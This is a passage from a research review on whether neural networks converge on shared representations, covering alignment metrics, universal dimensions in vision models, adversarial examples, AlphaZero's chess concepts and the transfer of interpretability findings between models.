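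The JEPA theorem also takes the pairs as given, much as Wentworth and Lorell take the parts of the system as given. On Flickr, the pairs came from people who had described the same photograph. Pairing video frames depends less on people, because the frames of a clip show connected moments whether or not anyone describes them. When Balestriero and LeCun trained image models on different frames of a clip instead of crops from a single frame, alignment with the good-view text model rose from 0.059 to 0.067. But DINOv2, which had learned from crops, agreed more with the image model trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on different frames (0.132). The contingent view would predict this, since the models trained on similar pairs agreed more.

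## What models have been measured to share, and what produces it

The video-frame experiment suggests that some of the agreement between models comes from how developers train them. Raw alignment scores overstate what the models have in common, so researchers have to establish that first before they can work out how much of it comes from training.

### Correcting the scores for chance

Two networks with nothing in common can still get a high CKA score. If each responded to 1,024 photographs with random numbers, their CKA would be about 0.2 with 256 numbers per photograph, 0.5 with 1,024, and 0.89 with 8,192. Random vectors with 8,192 entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so both kernels have large values where a photograph is compared with itself and much smaller values everywhere else. This shared pattern raises the CKA score.

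Gröger and colleagues showed that this matters for the PRH. They repeated the original test on 204 pairs of vision and language models, some of which used up to eight times as many numbers to represent each photograph as there were photographs. Real activations are more orderly than random numbers, which lowers the chance score, but wider models still score higher by chance. The mutual nearest-neighbour score mostly avoids the problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items, doesn't depend on width.

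The search for the best-matching layers favours deeper models too. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers, while two 40-layer models offer 1,600.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, then repeat the search for the best pair of layers. Any agreement that remains is due to chance. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of chance scores exceed. A score s from the correctly matched captions then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if it falls below the threshold.

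After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The models' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues called this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

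*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the correction can itself remove a trend. The threshold depends on whichever layers match best by chance, and these need not be the layers that produced the real score. Some invented figures show what can go wrong:

| | Small language model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Best real score, from a middle layer | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Threshold for that layer alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
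| Threshold for the search over all layers | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Corrected score, that layer alone | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Corrected score, search over all layers | 0.33 | 0.25 |

In this example, the large model's middle layer agrees more with the vision model, even after allowing for chance. But another of its layers spreads activations over many dimensions, which raises the threshold for the whole search and makes the large model look worse.

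Something similar seems to have happened with the first LLaMA models, where the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers instead compared fixed layers from the middle or end of the language model, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction. This reopens the question of whether models converge globally, but doesn't establish that they do. The agreement about neighbours doesn't depend on the answer.

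### Neighbours and distances

Unlike the neighbour score, CKA covers the whole set of inputs and takes account of how similar they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. They then measured the share of links that two models had in common, ignoring the lengths. After correction for chance, this global score also tended to rise with capability.

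The next test also required the lengths of shared links to agree. A shared link with scaled length a in one model and b in the other counts for exp(−|ln a − ln b|/τ), where τ sets how much mismatch the test tolerates. As τ decreased, the scores fell and the trend with capability flattened, for both neighbours and trees.

However, the stricter settings require distances to match very closely. A link that is 10% longer in one model keeps 91% of its weight when τ is 1, but less than 0.01% when τ is 0.01, which You and colleagues treat as moderate. Their results are good evidence that models don't share exact distances, but don't rule out rough agreement.

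The minimum spanning tree may also be weaker evidence about global structure than it appears. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that such links make up about 88% of those that vision and language models share. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The models share more of the other links than chance predicts, but it is unclear whether the number increases with model size.

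### Larger and less tidy data

Koepke and colleagues tested how far the agreement about neighbours extends by adding more photographs and captions. These are the scores for DINOv2 and one of the OpenLLaMA language models:

| Size of the set | Score for k = 10 | Score for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The chance level for k = 10 in the larger set is below one in a million, so luck can't explain the remaining agreement. But the models still disagree about more than 99% of neighbours. The score stays stable if k is always 1% of the set. In a set of 15 million, k is then 150,000, and comparing neighbour lists that long can show agreement about broad categories but not about fine distinctions.

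*From Plato to Aristotle* correctly attributes at least part of the fall to this change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer in a larger set. But the same change affects pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, and those pairs still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the enlarged sets. So models of one modality agree with each other on many fine distinctions, but not with models of the other modality.

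Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this gap. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They ranked all pairs of items by distance and compared the rankings across models. Agreement between vision and language models improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off at 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. The gap was much smaller when they compared only the average of each category, with a correlation of 0.79 between vision and language and 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models.

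Real collections also don't pair images and captions one to one, as the original test set did. Alignment fell when the researchers included up to 11 captions per image or 12 images per caption. They attribute this mainly to a fault in the measure, because an image's nearest neighbour may now be another picture with the same caption, and that pair of images has no counterpart on the text side.

The link between alignment and capability looks weaker for newer models too. Among 55 language models, the strongest recent ones aligned less well with DINOv2 than the original trend predicted from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by HellaSwag scores or by how well the models predicted Wikipedia text.

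The remaining similarity is mostly broad agreement about which things belong together. This could support shared categories, since a dog's neighbours in both models may be other dogs. It doesn't show that the models place dogs at similar distances from wolves, or that the direction separating dogs from wolves in one model also separates them in the other.

### Shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why models might share neighbours but not distances. They suggest that each thing has a few attributes out of a very long list, and that a model represents the thing by adding up one direction per attribute:

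f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, and it is the same for every model. M(X) lists a particular model's weights for those attributes, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A contains the model's direction for each attribute.

Suppose dogs and wolves share fur, four legs and a tail, and cars have none of these. One model may give most weight to fur and another to legs. Dogs will be close to wolves and far from cars in both models, but the exact distances will differ, and the directions for fur may differ too. If the directions for different attributes interfere little with one another and the noise is small, things that share enough attributes will be neighbours in every model.

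Researchers used sparse autoencoders to test whether shared attributes produce the alignment across modalities. If they do, the sparse features should align better than the original activations, and they often did. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the rest also consistently raised alignment, so some of the apparent disagreement between models is superficial.

They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones. The results are consistent with noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common has half the noise. This statistical explanation is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the models are estimating. How often people write a word depends on their interests as well as on the world. The shared list of attributes could likewise reflect the things themselves or how people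 usually describe them.

### Molecules, materials and proteins

One way to reduce the influence of human interests is to study models that don't learn from ordinary text and photographs. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on scientific data. Some take a molecule's formula written as a string of characters, others take the positions of its atoms, and others take a protein's sequence or structure. A few are general language models.

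Models that read molecules as strings agreed noticeably with models that read atomic positions, and more than vision and language models agree with each other on a related measure of neighbours. The molecules were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the string contained most of the information in the positions, which favours agreement. For proteins, models of sequence and structure agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best comparable pairs for small molecules. But two of the protein systems, ESM3 and ProstT5, had trained on both sequences and structures, so not all the models being compared were independent.

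The models also seemed to converge as they improved. The better a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. The PRH predicts this pattern, which appears here in data without photographs, captions or everyday concepts.

But training data mattered more than architecture when the models processed materials like those they were trained on. For example, an eSEN model trained on the OMat24 dataset was more similar to EqV2, a different architecture trained on the same data, than to another eSEN model trained on the MPTrj dataset. Both datasets describe matter that obeys the same physics, so shared physics alone did not make the models equally similar.

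The pattern reversed for molecules unlike most models' training data. Nearly all the models performed poorly on these molecules, yet their representations carried very similar information and grouped by architecture instead. Edamadaka and colleagues infer that the representations had lost details needed for large, complex molecules. Agreement between models can therefore indicate shared limitations.

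One model of small molecules, MACE-OFF, predicted energies well but did not align with the other strong models. The researchers suggest that it had learned something too specialised, and it did do worse than one of the others on a more varied test. But it had also trained on a different dataset, with target energies from a different version of the approximate quantum calculations used to train such models, so its case could support either view. These calculations are a human product too, and models that learn from the same approximation may share its errors.

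Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's materials models are still limited by their data and that more varied data should make their representations more similar. This may be true, but so far the comparison of eSEN and EqV2 favours the contingent view.

### What fitting the same data guarantees

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* gives a theoretical argument for the importance of data. It uses Bayesian learning, in which a learner spreads its belief over many possible network settings and updates that belief with each observation. The belief comes to concentrate on the settings that best approximate the data distribution.

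The concentration is fast. Suppose the natural logarithm of the probability that one setting gives each observation is, on average, 0.01 higher than under another setting. After 1,000 observations, the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. After 10,000, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. If two networks are flexible enough to fit the data distribution, enough data will lead them to the same function, and the paper concludes that their representations will align.

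The paper also proves a "disunion theorem", by which networks that differ in what they can approximate learn distinct representations, and the separation between them grows exponentially with the amount of data. More data therefore doesn't help a network that can't express the best solution match one that can.

Networks that learn the same function don't necessarily learn the same representation, because they can produce identical outputs from different internal codes, as in Wentworth's encryption example. Even if they do share a representation, the argument can't show whether it reflects the world or only the data, because the "true distribution" in the theorem is the distribution the training data come from. Suppose that dogs spend half their time indoors, but nine in ten photographs of dogs show them outside. Every sufficiently flexible model trained on these photographs will learn the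 figure of nine in ten, and more photographs of the same kind will only bring its estimate closer to that figure.

Both sides can accept this result, because models that fit the data will converge on whatever the data reflect, whether that is the world itself or what people choose to record. The paper also describes the PRH as a claim about networks trained on similar data, whereas Huh and colleagues extend it to different data and modalities. Supporting that extension requires showing that the different datasets contain the same structure and explaining where that structure comes from.

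### A convention about time

Models can also agree on things that physics doesn't determine. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They converted the responses into vectors and plotted them in two dimensions. Most fell into two regions, a large one for "time is a river" and a smaller one for "time is a weaver".

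The description of two metaphors turned out to be misleading, because one metaphor dominated and the many others were rare. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, labelled the metaphors in responses from 43 of the original study's models. The river appeared in 90.2% of responses, the thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. In new responses from 15 other models, the river appeared in 80.5%. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so it is a stronger example than most.

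As with CKA, the similarity scores needed a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to be less similar. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the original study's main threshold for similarity. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded it two to three times as often, so the models do repeat ideas, though less than the original comparison implied.

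Nothing in physics makes time more like a river than a thief, so the example suggests that models can agree on a convention. The image may appeal partly because time seems to flow in one direction, but people have also used it since Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and text written by other models as possible causes, but leave the question open. Neither study measured how often people would choose the river, so the models could be reproducing a human habit or exaggerating it.

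The example is about what models write, which is only indirect evidence about their representations. A model could represent a dozen metaphors and choose the most familiar one. Results from reworded prompts suggest that the convergence partly reflects which option models choose by default. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34% when prompts asked for startling images or told the model to avoid the usual answer.

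### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary the system that models learn about independently of how they learn about it. For example, they could train one model on sonar recordings of a stretch of ocean, and another on temperature and pressure recordings of the same stretch. The models would have different architectures and learn from different years of data, without text or human labels. The researchers could place the instruments at random, so that the data didn't follow human interests. They would then compare the models on a third period in which both kinds of instrument had recorded the same places.

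High alignment would be hard to attribute to shared data or senses. It could still come from something common to all neural networks, so the researchers would need a control in which the instruments stay the same but the system changes. A simulated ocean would allow this, because its currents could follow different laws. The two explanations make opposite predictions:

| Models compared | If the system produces the agreement | If shared training produces it |
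|---|---|---|
| Same ocean, different instruments and architectures | High alignment | Low alignment |
| Different oceans, same instruments and architecture | Low alignment | High alignment |

The scores would need to be corrected for chance and compared with scores from untrained networks. The test set would also need to be dense enough to reveal finer distinctions than broad categories, since two models could both represent day and night differently but have little else in common.

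A version of the experiment that uses materials models would take fewer resources. Researchers could take two sets of materials with no compounds in common, calculate the energies in each set by two different methods, and train the same architecture separately on each of the four resulting datasets. If models trained on different materials aligned only when their energies came from the same method, they would probably be learning that method's quirks. If they also aligned when the methods differed, the physics of the materials would be the better explanation.

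The answer may well differ from one concept to another. The contingent view and the NAH both allow that models with different instruments will find solid objects. The two views differ on variables that only some instruments make easy to notice, so testing those would be the most informative.

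## Whether the shared structure matches human concepts

Models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. A feature that a model has learned therefore falls into one of four groups, depending on whether other models have it and whether people recognise it:

| | People recognise it | People don't recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Many models have it | Responds to photographs of animals | Responds to a faint pattern that makes several classifiers report a toaster |
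| Few models have it | Responds to one unusual texture | Responds to photographs with nothing visibly in common |

The PRH predicts that capable models will share many features, but makes no prediction about whether those features match human concepts. The NAH predicts that most shared features will match human concepts. To test this, researchers have to identify shared features without searching only for concepts that people have already named.

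### The dimensions of 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did this with 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They took each model's activations from the layer just before the output. For every pair of photographs, they converted the distance d between their activation vectors into a similarity from 0 to 1 using exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

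They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Every photograph gets 50 numbers, called loadings, none of which may be negative. The inner product of two photographs' loadings should roughly equal their similarity. Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

| Photograph | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ladybird | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Tomato | 0 | 0.9 |

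The dog and the ladybird have a similarity of 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), all of it from dimension 1. The ladybird and the tomato have a similarity of 0.63, all of it from dimension 2. Someone who looked at the photographs with the highest loadings might call the dimensions "animal" and "red".

The ban on negative numbers matters because a kernel alone doesn't determine the axes, as the rotated circles and squares showed. In the example with the dog and the tomato, any rotation that did more than swap the two columns would make at least one of their loadings negative. The method therefore picks out particular dimensions, which researchers can compare between models and show to people.

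To score how universal a dimension is, Mahner and colleagues matched each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model, choosing the pairs with the highest total agreement. They measured agreement as the squared cosine of the angle between two dimensions' lists of loadings, which is 1 if the loadings are proportional across all the photographs and 0 if no photograph has a positive loading on both. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for the agreement that remains after shuffling the photographs. A universality of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

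The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at only 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached about 64% of the practical maximum. Most models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

The researchers then asked online participants to label 1,059 representative dimensions. For each one, participants saw the 64 photographs with the highest loadings and judged whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. Participants labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, they judged that the photographs shared a concept, with or without a shared appearance.

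This is the best evidence so far that what vision models share is mostly recognisable to people. It also gives examples for every cell of the table, since about a fifth of the least universal dimensions made sense to participants and a few of the most universal did not. But a dimension labelled "neither" could be noise rather than an alien concept. Participants also saw only the strongest examples of each dimension. A dimension whose top 64 photographs all show animals might also respond weakly to fur coats, and so not quite match the human concept of an animal.

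A second test avoided this problem by using all the photographs. Differences between kinds of object accounted for about 78% of the variation in loadings for the most universal tenth of dimensions, but only about 29% for the least universal tenth. The rest of the variation was between photographs of the same kind of object.

Mahner and colleagues also compared the models with human judgements of similarity, using an earlier experiment in which people saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted these choices (a correlation of 0.76). When each model's dimensions were split into a more universal half and a less universal half, the more universal half predicted 42% of the choices and the other half 37%. Guessing would get 33%, so even the more universal dimensions predicted individual choices only modestly better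 than guessing.

Removing a less universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one did. A typical model therefore has a core that people can recognise and a good deal of other structure that matters about as much to how it compares photographs.

### What failed to explain universality

The researchers looked for whatever makes some models more universal than others, and most of the obvious candidates failed:

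| Factor | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | Correlation of −0.04 |
| Number of parameters | 162 | Correlation of 0.08 |
| Type of architecture | 64, all trained to classify the same images | No significant difference |
| Larger or smaller version of ImageNet | 12, matched by architecture | No significant difference |
| Training with or without captions | 9 | No significant difference |
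| Method of learning without labels | 10 | No significant difference |

Some of these groups were too small to rule out a real effect. For example, contrastive models scored about 1.8 standard deviations higher than other models trained without labels. That is a large difference, but with only ten models it fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.

Narrowly trained networks scored lower. Those trained on a single visual task averaged between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the type of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. Among them, networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, and one trained to remove noise from images scored lowest. In a separate comparison of four models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored about 0.10.

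Huh and colleagues expected models that handle more tasks to have more in common, and these results support that, since models trained on one task had less in common. Huh and colleagues also expected more competent models to agree more, but accuracy made no difference here.

Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself. That is plausible, but the models they tested suit tasks people find useful, and the photographs show everyday objects. Nobody varied the human contribution to the data, the factor that matters most to the contingent view.

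Brain recordings allow a comparison that doesn't depend on people's labels. In two macaques, models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. However, Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, points out that artificial networks account for only about half of the variation in this region's activity, much as they did ten years ago, and that the most accurate image classifiers now predict it less well than weaker ones. He also describes an experiment in which Muzellec and Kar reversed the usual test and predicted the networks' units from the neurons. This was harder, which suggests that the networks represent things the recorded neurons don't. The evidence on language is also mixed. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language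 Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they support convergence between brains and language models. But in one of those studies, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed after the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions.

### Images that fool models but not people

Mineault suggests that the extra structure in artificial networks may include brittle features, which help on ordinary photographs but stop working after small changes to the image. As evidence, he cites Muzellec and Kar's finding that networks trained to resist such changes are easier to predict from brain activity.

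Brittle features make adversarial images possible. For example, barely visible changes to an image of an apple can lead a classifier to label it a toaster. In a common test, each colour value may change by at most 8 out of 255, or about 3%.

A simple classifier shows how such small changes can matter. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score for "toaster". Changing one number by 3% of its range moves the score by only 0.0003. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 by that much, each in the direction that raises the score, can raise it by more than 0.9. To a person, the change looks like faint noise.

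The study of 162 models could easily have missed features like these. Its method gives little weight to features that barely vary across ordinary photographs, and an attacker can exploit such features. Wentworth replies that natural abstractions are discrete, so small differences between minds shouldn't matter. This reply faces a similar problem, because an attacker searches for the cases where a small difference does matter.

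Adversarial images made for one model often fool others, even models with different architectures and separately collected training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that this happens because ordinary datasets contain brittle patterns that still predict the labels. Because these patterns also help on new photographs, different classifiers learn similar ones, so an attack that exploits them in one classifier works on another.

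To support this, they altered photographs slightly so that a classifier mislabelled them, then trained new classifiers on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. To a person, the training set would have seemed full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. The new classifiers still labelled ordinary photographs with accuracy well above chance. The faint changes must therefore have carried information about real cats, even though people couldn't see it.

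If this is right, models share features that people don't use, and some of those features reflect real regularities in photographs. This would fit the PRH but not human-compatibility.

Transfer of a targeted attack is much better evidence of a shared feature than transfer of an untargeted one, because the second model has to make the same mistake, such as classifying an image as a toaster. In an untargeted attack, the second model only has to get the label wrong, which it might do for a different reason than the first model. However, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) notes that targeted attacks are much harder to transfer.

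The same paper found that attacks transfer better if they are designed against a robust classifier, one that resists small changes to its input. Such attacks have to use robust features, so the paper takes their better transfer as evidence that robust features are more universal than brittle ones. Robust features also tend to look more meaningful to people, so this result agrees with Mahner and colleagues' finding that the most widely shared dimensions are the ones people can recognise.

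*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) further narrowed the claim about brittle features by testing whether they remain useful to models trained in a different way, for example without labels. They were much less useful to those models, and adversarial images made using one kind of training were much less likely to fool models trained in another way. Models trained in similar ways do seem to share features that people don't use, but these features look more like products of a particular kind of training than part of a universal description of the world, as the contingent view would predict.

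Human and machine vision may also differ less than they seem to. Other researchers have found that adversarial images partly fool people who see them only very briefly.

### Classifiers that look at several scales

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took this as a clue about why models are easy to fool. People see a cat from many distances and angles, with constantly moving eyes, whereas a classifier usually gets one sharp, still picture. They therefore gave their classifier four versions of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise and small shifts in position.

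Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used the network's intermediate layers, combining predictions from several layers with a rule that stops any single one from dominating. When an attack makes an ordinary classifier label a dog as a car, probes on most of the earlier layers still classify the image as a dog, and the mistake appears only in the last few. The human category is therefore still available inside the model, although the output is wrong.

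The resulting classifiers' mistakes often made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and spiky. When the researchers altered a plain grey square to raise the model's score for a given category as far as possible, they got pictures that people could recognise, whereas the same procedure with a standard classifier produced noise.

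However, each colour value in these examples could change by up to 128 steps out of 255, compared with 8 in the usual test. Changes that large are enough to draw a mountain into the image. The examples therefore show what strongly leads the classifier to predict a mountain, but not whether tiny changes can still make it misclassify an image.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their best classifiers also resisted small changes, correctly labelling about 72% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that these figures were far too high. Attackers usually look for the direction in which small pixel changes do the most damage. The randomness and the rule for combining layers had made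 this direction harder to find, but the classifiers were still vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues attacked a version that averaged the layers, then used the resulting images against the original design. Accuracy on the versions they tested fell from 62% to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to about 14% on CIFAR-100. Some, but not all, of the successful changes still looked meaningful, such as a cat that acquired features of a dog.

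*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* interprets the original results as evidence that human-like visual concepts depend on architecture. On this reading, photographs from the internet are enough to produce human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if the classifier has to process images at several scales. The later tests weaken this argument. Processing images at several scales does seem to bring a classifier's typical mountain closer to what people would draw, but the classifier remains sensitive to many small patterns that people ignore, so its concept is still not quite the human one.

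This is also consistent with the finding that architecture type makes little difference to universality. Mahner and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary photographs, where standard classifiers and people mostly agree, whereas Fort and Lakshminarayanan studied what happens when someone searches for disagreement. An AI system whose concepts match ours in nearly every normal situation could still be unsafe if it, or someone using it, searched hard for the exceptions.

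### Distinctions without a human description

The labels that models give adversarial images, such as "toaster", are still familiar to people. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that language models also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations, and note that separately trained models could all converge on the same one. Finding a representation in many models would then not indicate whether people could understand it.

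Their argument separates finding a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might locate a pattern of activations, predict when it will occur, and show that changing it reliably changes the model's behaviour, all without knowing what it stands for. They could still label it with a number and study it.

To show that there is room for such representations, Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of possible distinctions inside a model with the number of possible descriptions. Finite strings of symbols can be put in a numbered list, but the subsets of an infinite set can't, so if a model has infinitely many internal states, some distinctions between them have no finite description. Real networks have finitely many states, but the number of distinctions is still enormous. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint states, and there are 2^1,024 ways, or about 10^308, to divide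 these into two labelled groups.

The calculation is correct, but we can learn very little about AI from it. A thermometer with 1,024 possible readings has just as many distinctions between its readings, and that is no reason to think it has alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these distinctions are arbitrary, and reserve the term "representation" for those that a model reliably uses. Wentworth starts from a similar count in his argument about babies and the word "apple", but concludes the opposite, that learners must strongly favour a tiny fraction of the possible categories. It matters which distinctions training favours, and we can't determine that by counting the possibilities.

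Their more persuasive argument is that researchers may keep finding familiar concepts in models because of where they have looked. Probes need labels, and steering vectors usually start from a contrast that somebody has thought of, such as honest and dishonest answers. Even methods that don't need labels tend to count as successful only if people can name what they find. Pierucci and colleagues compare this search problem to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe.

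The study of 162 vision models partly avoids this bias, because the method extracted the dimensions before anyone labelled them, and participants were free to answer "neither". They gave that answer for only 4% of the most universal dimensions, and the share should have been higher if models had many strong features in common that people couldn't interpret. But the study covered only 50 dimensions per model, used photographs of everyday objects, and relied on a method chosen partly because it tends to give interpretable results. Language models might differ, and so might models of data that people can't perceive directly. Pierucci and colleagues mention one source of such data, electronic noses, which record how an array of gas sensors responds to a chemical over time.

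A missing word is also easy to confuse with a missing concept. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English uses one word for both. English speakers can still see the difference and learn the Russian words. Pierucci and colleagues make this distinction, which sets a high standard for a xeno-representation because people would have to lack the concept even after a serious attempt to teach it.

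They propose looking for patterns that recur reliably and affect a model's behaviour, but for which every attempted description is poor or unstable. They don't yet have an example. Even a good candidate would leave some doubt, because there might be a good description that nobody has found yet.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a machine. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. Players have spent centuries developing concepts for chess, so researchers have a good idea of what people already know. They can check whether someone has learned something new by asking them to solve positions.

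In an earlier study, described in The Decoder's *alphazero learns human concepts*, researchers used about 100,000 human games to probe AlphaZero for chess concepts such as king safety and material advantage. They found similarities between what the network had learned and the way people think about the game. During training, the network learned the values of the pieces before its knowledge of openings grew rapidly.

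The human concepts found in AlphaZero are better evidence against simple copying than anything from language models, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. But people and AlphaZero play the same game, with rules that people invented, and both are trying to win, so the contingent view also predicts that they would share concepts. The probes could find only concepts that players had already named, so they can't show how much else the network had learned.

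Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge, and represented each one by a set of puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four did better after studying examples with solutions.

The result suggests that some of AlphaZero's concepts are new to the best players in the world but still learnable, so an unfamiliar concept need not be incomprehensible. Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and a proof of concept, and it had only four participants. The researchers had also selected the concepts before testing them on the grandmasters, so the grandmasters' success can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Better moves also don't prove that a player has learned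 the network's concept, because a grandmaster might have found a different rule that gives the same answers in those positions.

The study also involved only one system. It shows that people can learn some of a model's concepts, but not that they can learn the concepts all models share. To find out whether the new concepts are universal, researchers would have to look for them in chess programs with other designs.

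### Three meanings of human-compatible

The chess results show that "human-compatible" can mean at least three things. People may already use a concept, as with king safety. They may be able to learn it, as the grandmasters seem to have done. Or it may be only decodable, meaning researchers can detect it and predict its effects with a computer but can't use it in their own thinking.

The NAH's claim of human-compatibility needs the strictest meaning, that people already use the concepts. The evidence for the weaker meanings is useful, but it supports a weaker claim:

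| Evidence | Meaning it supports | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The most universal dimensions of vision models | Already used, in most cases | Participants judged only the strongest examples |
| King safety and similar concepts in AlphaZero | Already used | The probes looked only for named concepts |
| New chess concepts from AlphaZero | Learnable | Four exceptional players and one system |
| Brittle features that classifiers share | Only decodable, so far | They transfer poorly between kinds of training |
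| Xeno-representations | None yet | Nobody has identified one |

The colour study also belongs with the concepts people already use, though the match between text models and human perception was only partial.

A concept that is only decodable can later become learnable. Nobody understood the method that a small network used for modular addition until researchers worked it out, and now anyone with the right mathematics can follow it. Some other concepts may become learnable in the same way, but understanding even that very small network took considerable work, and nobody knows how many of a large model's unfamiliar features would be worth the effort.

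## Whether interpretability tools carry over from one model to another

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in image classifiers. They called a direction in a layer's activations a feature, and a group of features with the connections between them a circuit. They proposed that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, a claim they called universality. Such time-consuming work is much more useful if its results also hold for other models.

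Olah and colleagues had only thin evidence that features recur across networks, and they called it anecdotal. They had found detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse detail in four kinds of image network. Some of these features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of scenes instead of objects. But curves are an efficient way to describe small patches of any image, so their recurrence is weak evidence that features for dog heads or cars recur too. Olah and colleagues also warned that two different features can respond to the same photographs. For example, detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies would often be active together.

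They compared their work to cell biology. If every species had completely different structures in its cells, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for those features in each new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and start again whenever developers replaced them.

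### Methods, findings and artefacts

Work on one model can pay off on another in three ways, which require different amounts of convergence:

| What carries over | Example | What the models must share |
|---|---|---|
| A method | Researchers train a new sentiment probe on the second model | Very little, as long as each model represents sentiment in a way that a probe can detect |
| A finding | Researchers discover a curve detector in both models | The same variable, in any form |
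| An artefact | The first model's sentiment probe works in the second after a simple conversion | The same variable, and activations arranged similarly enough for the conversion to work |

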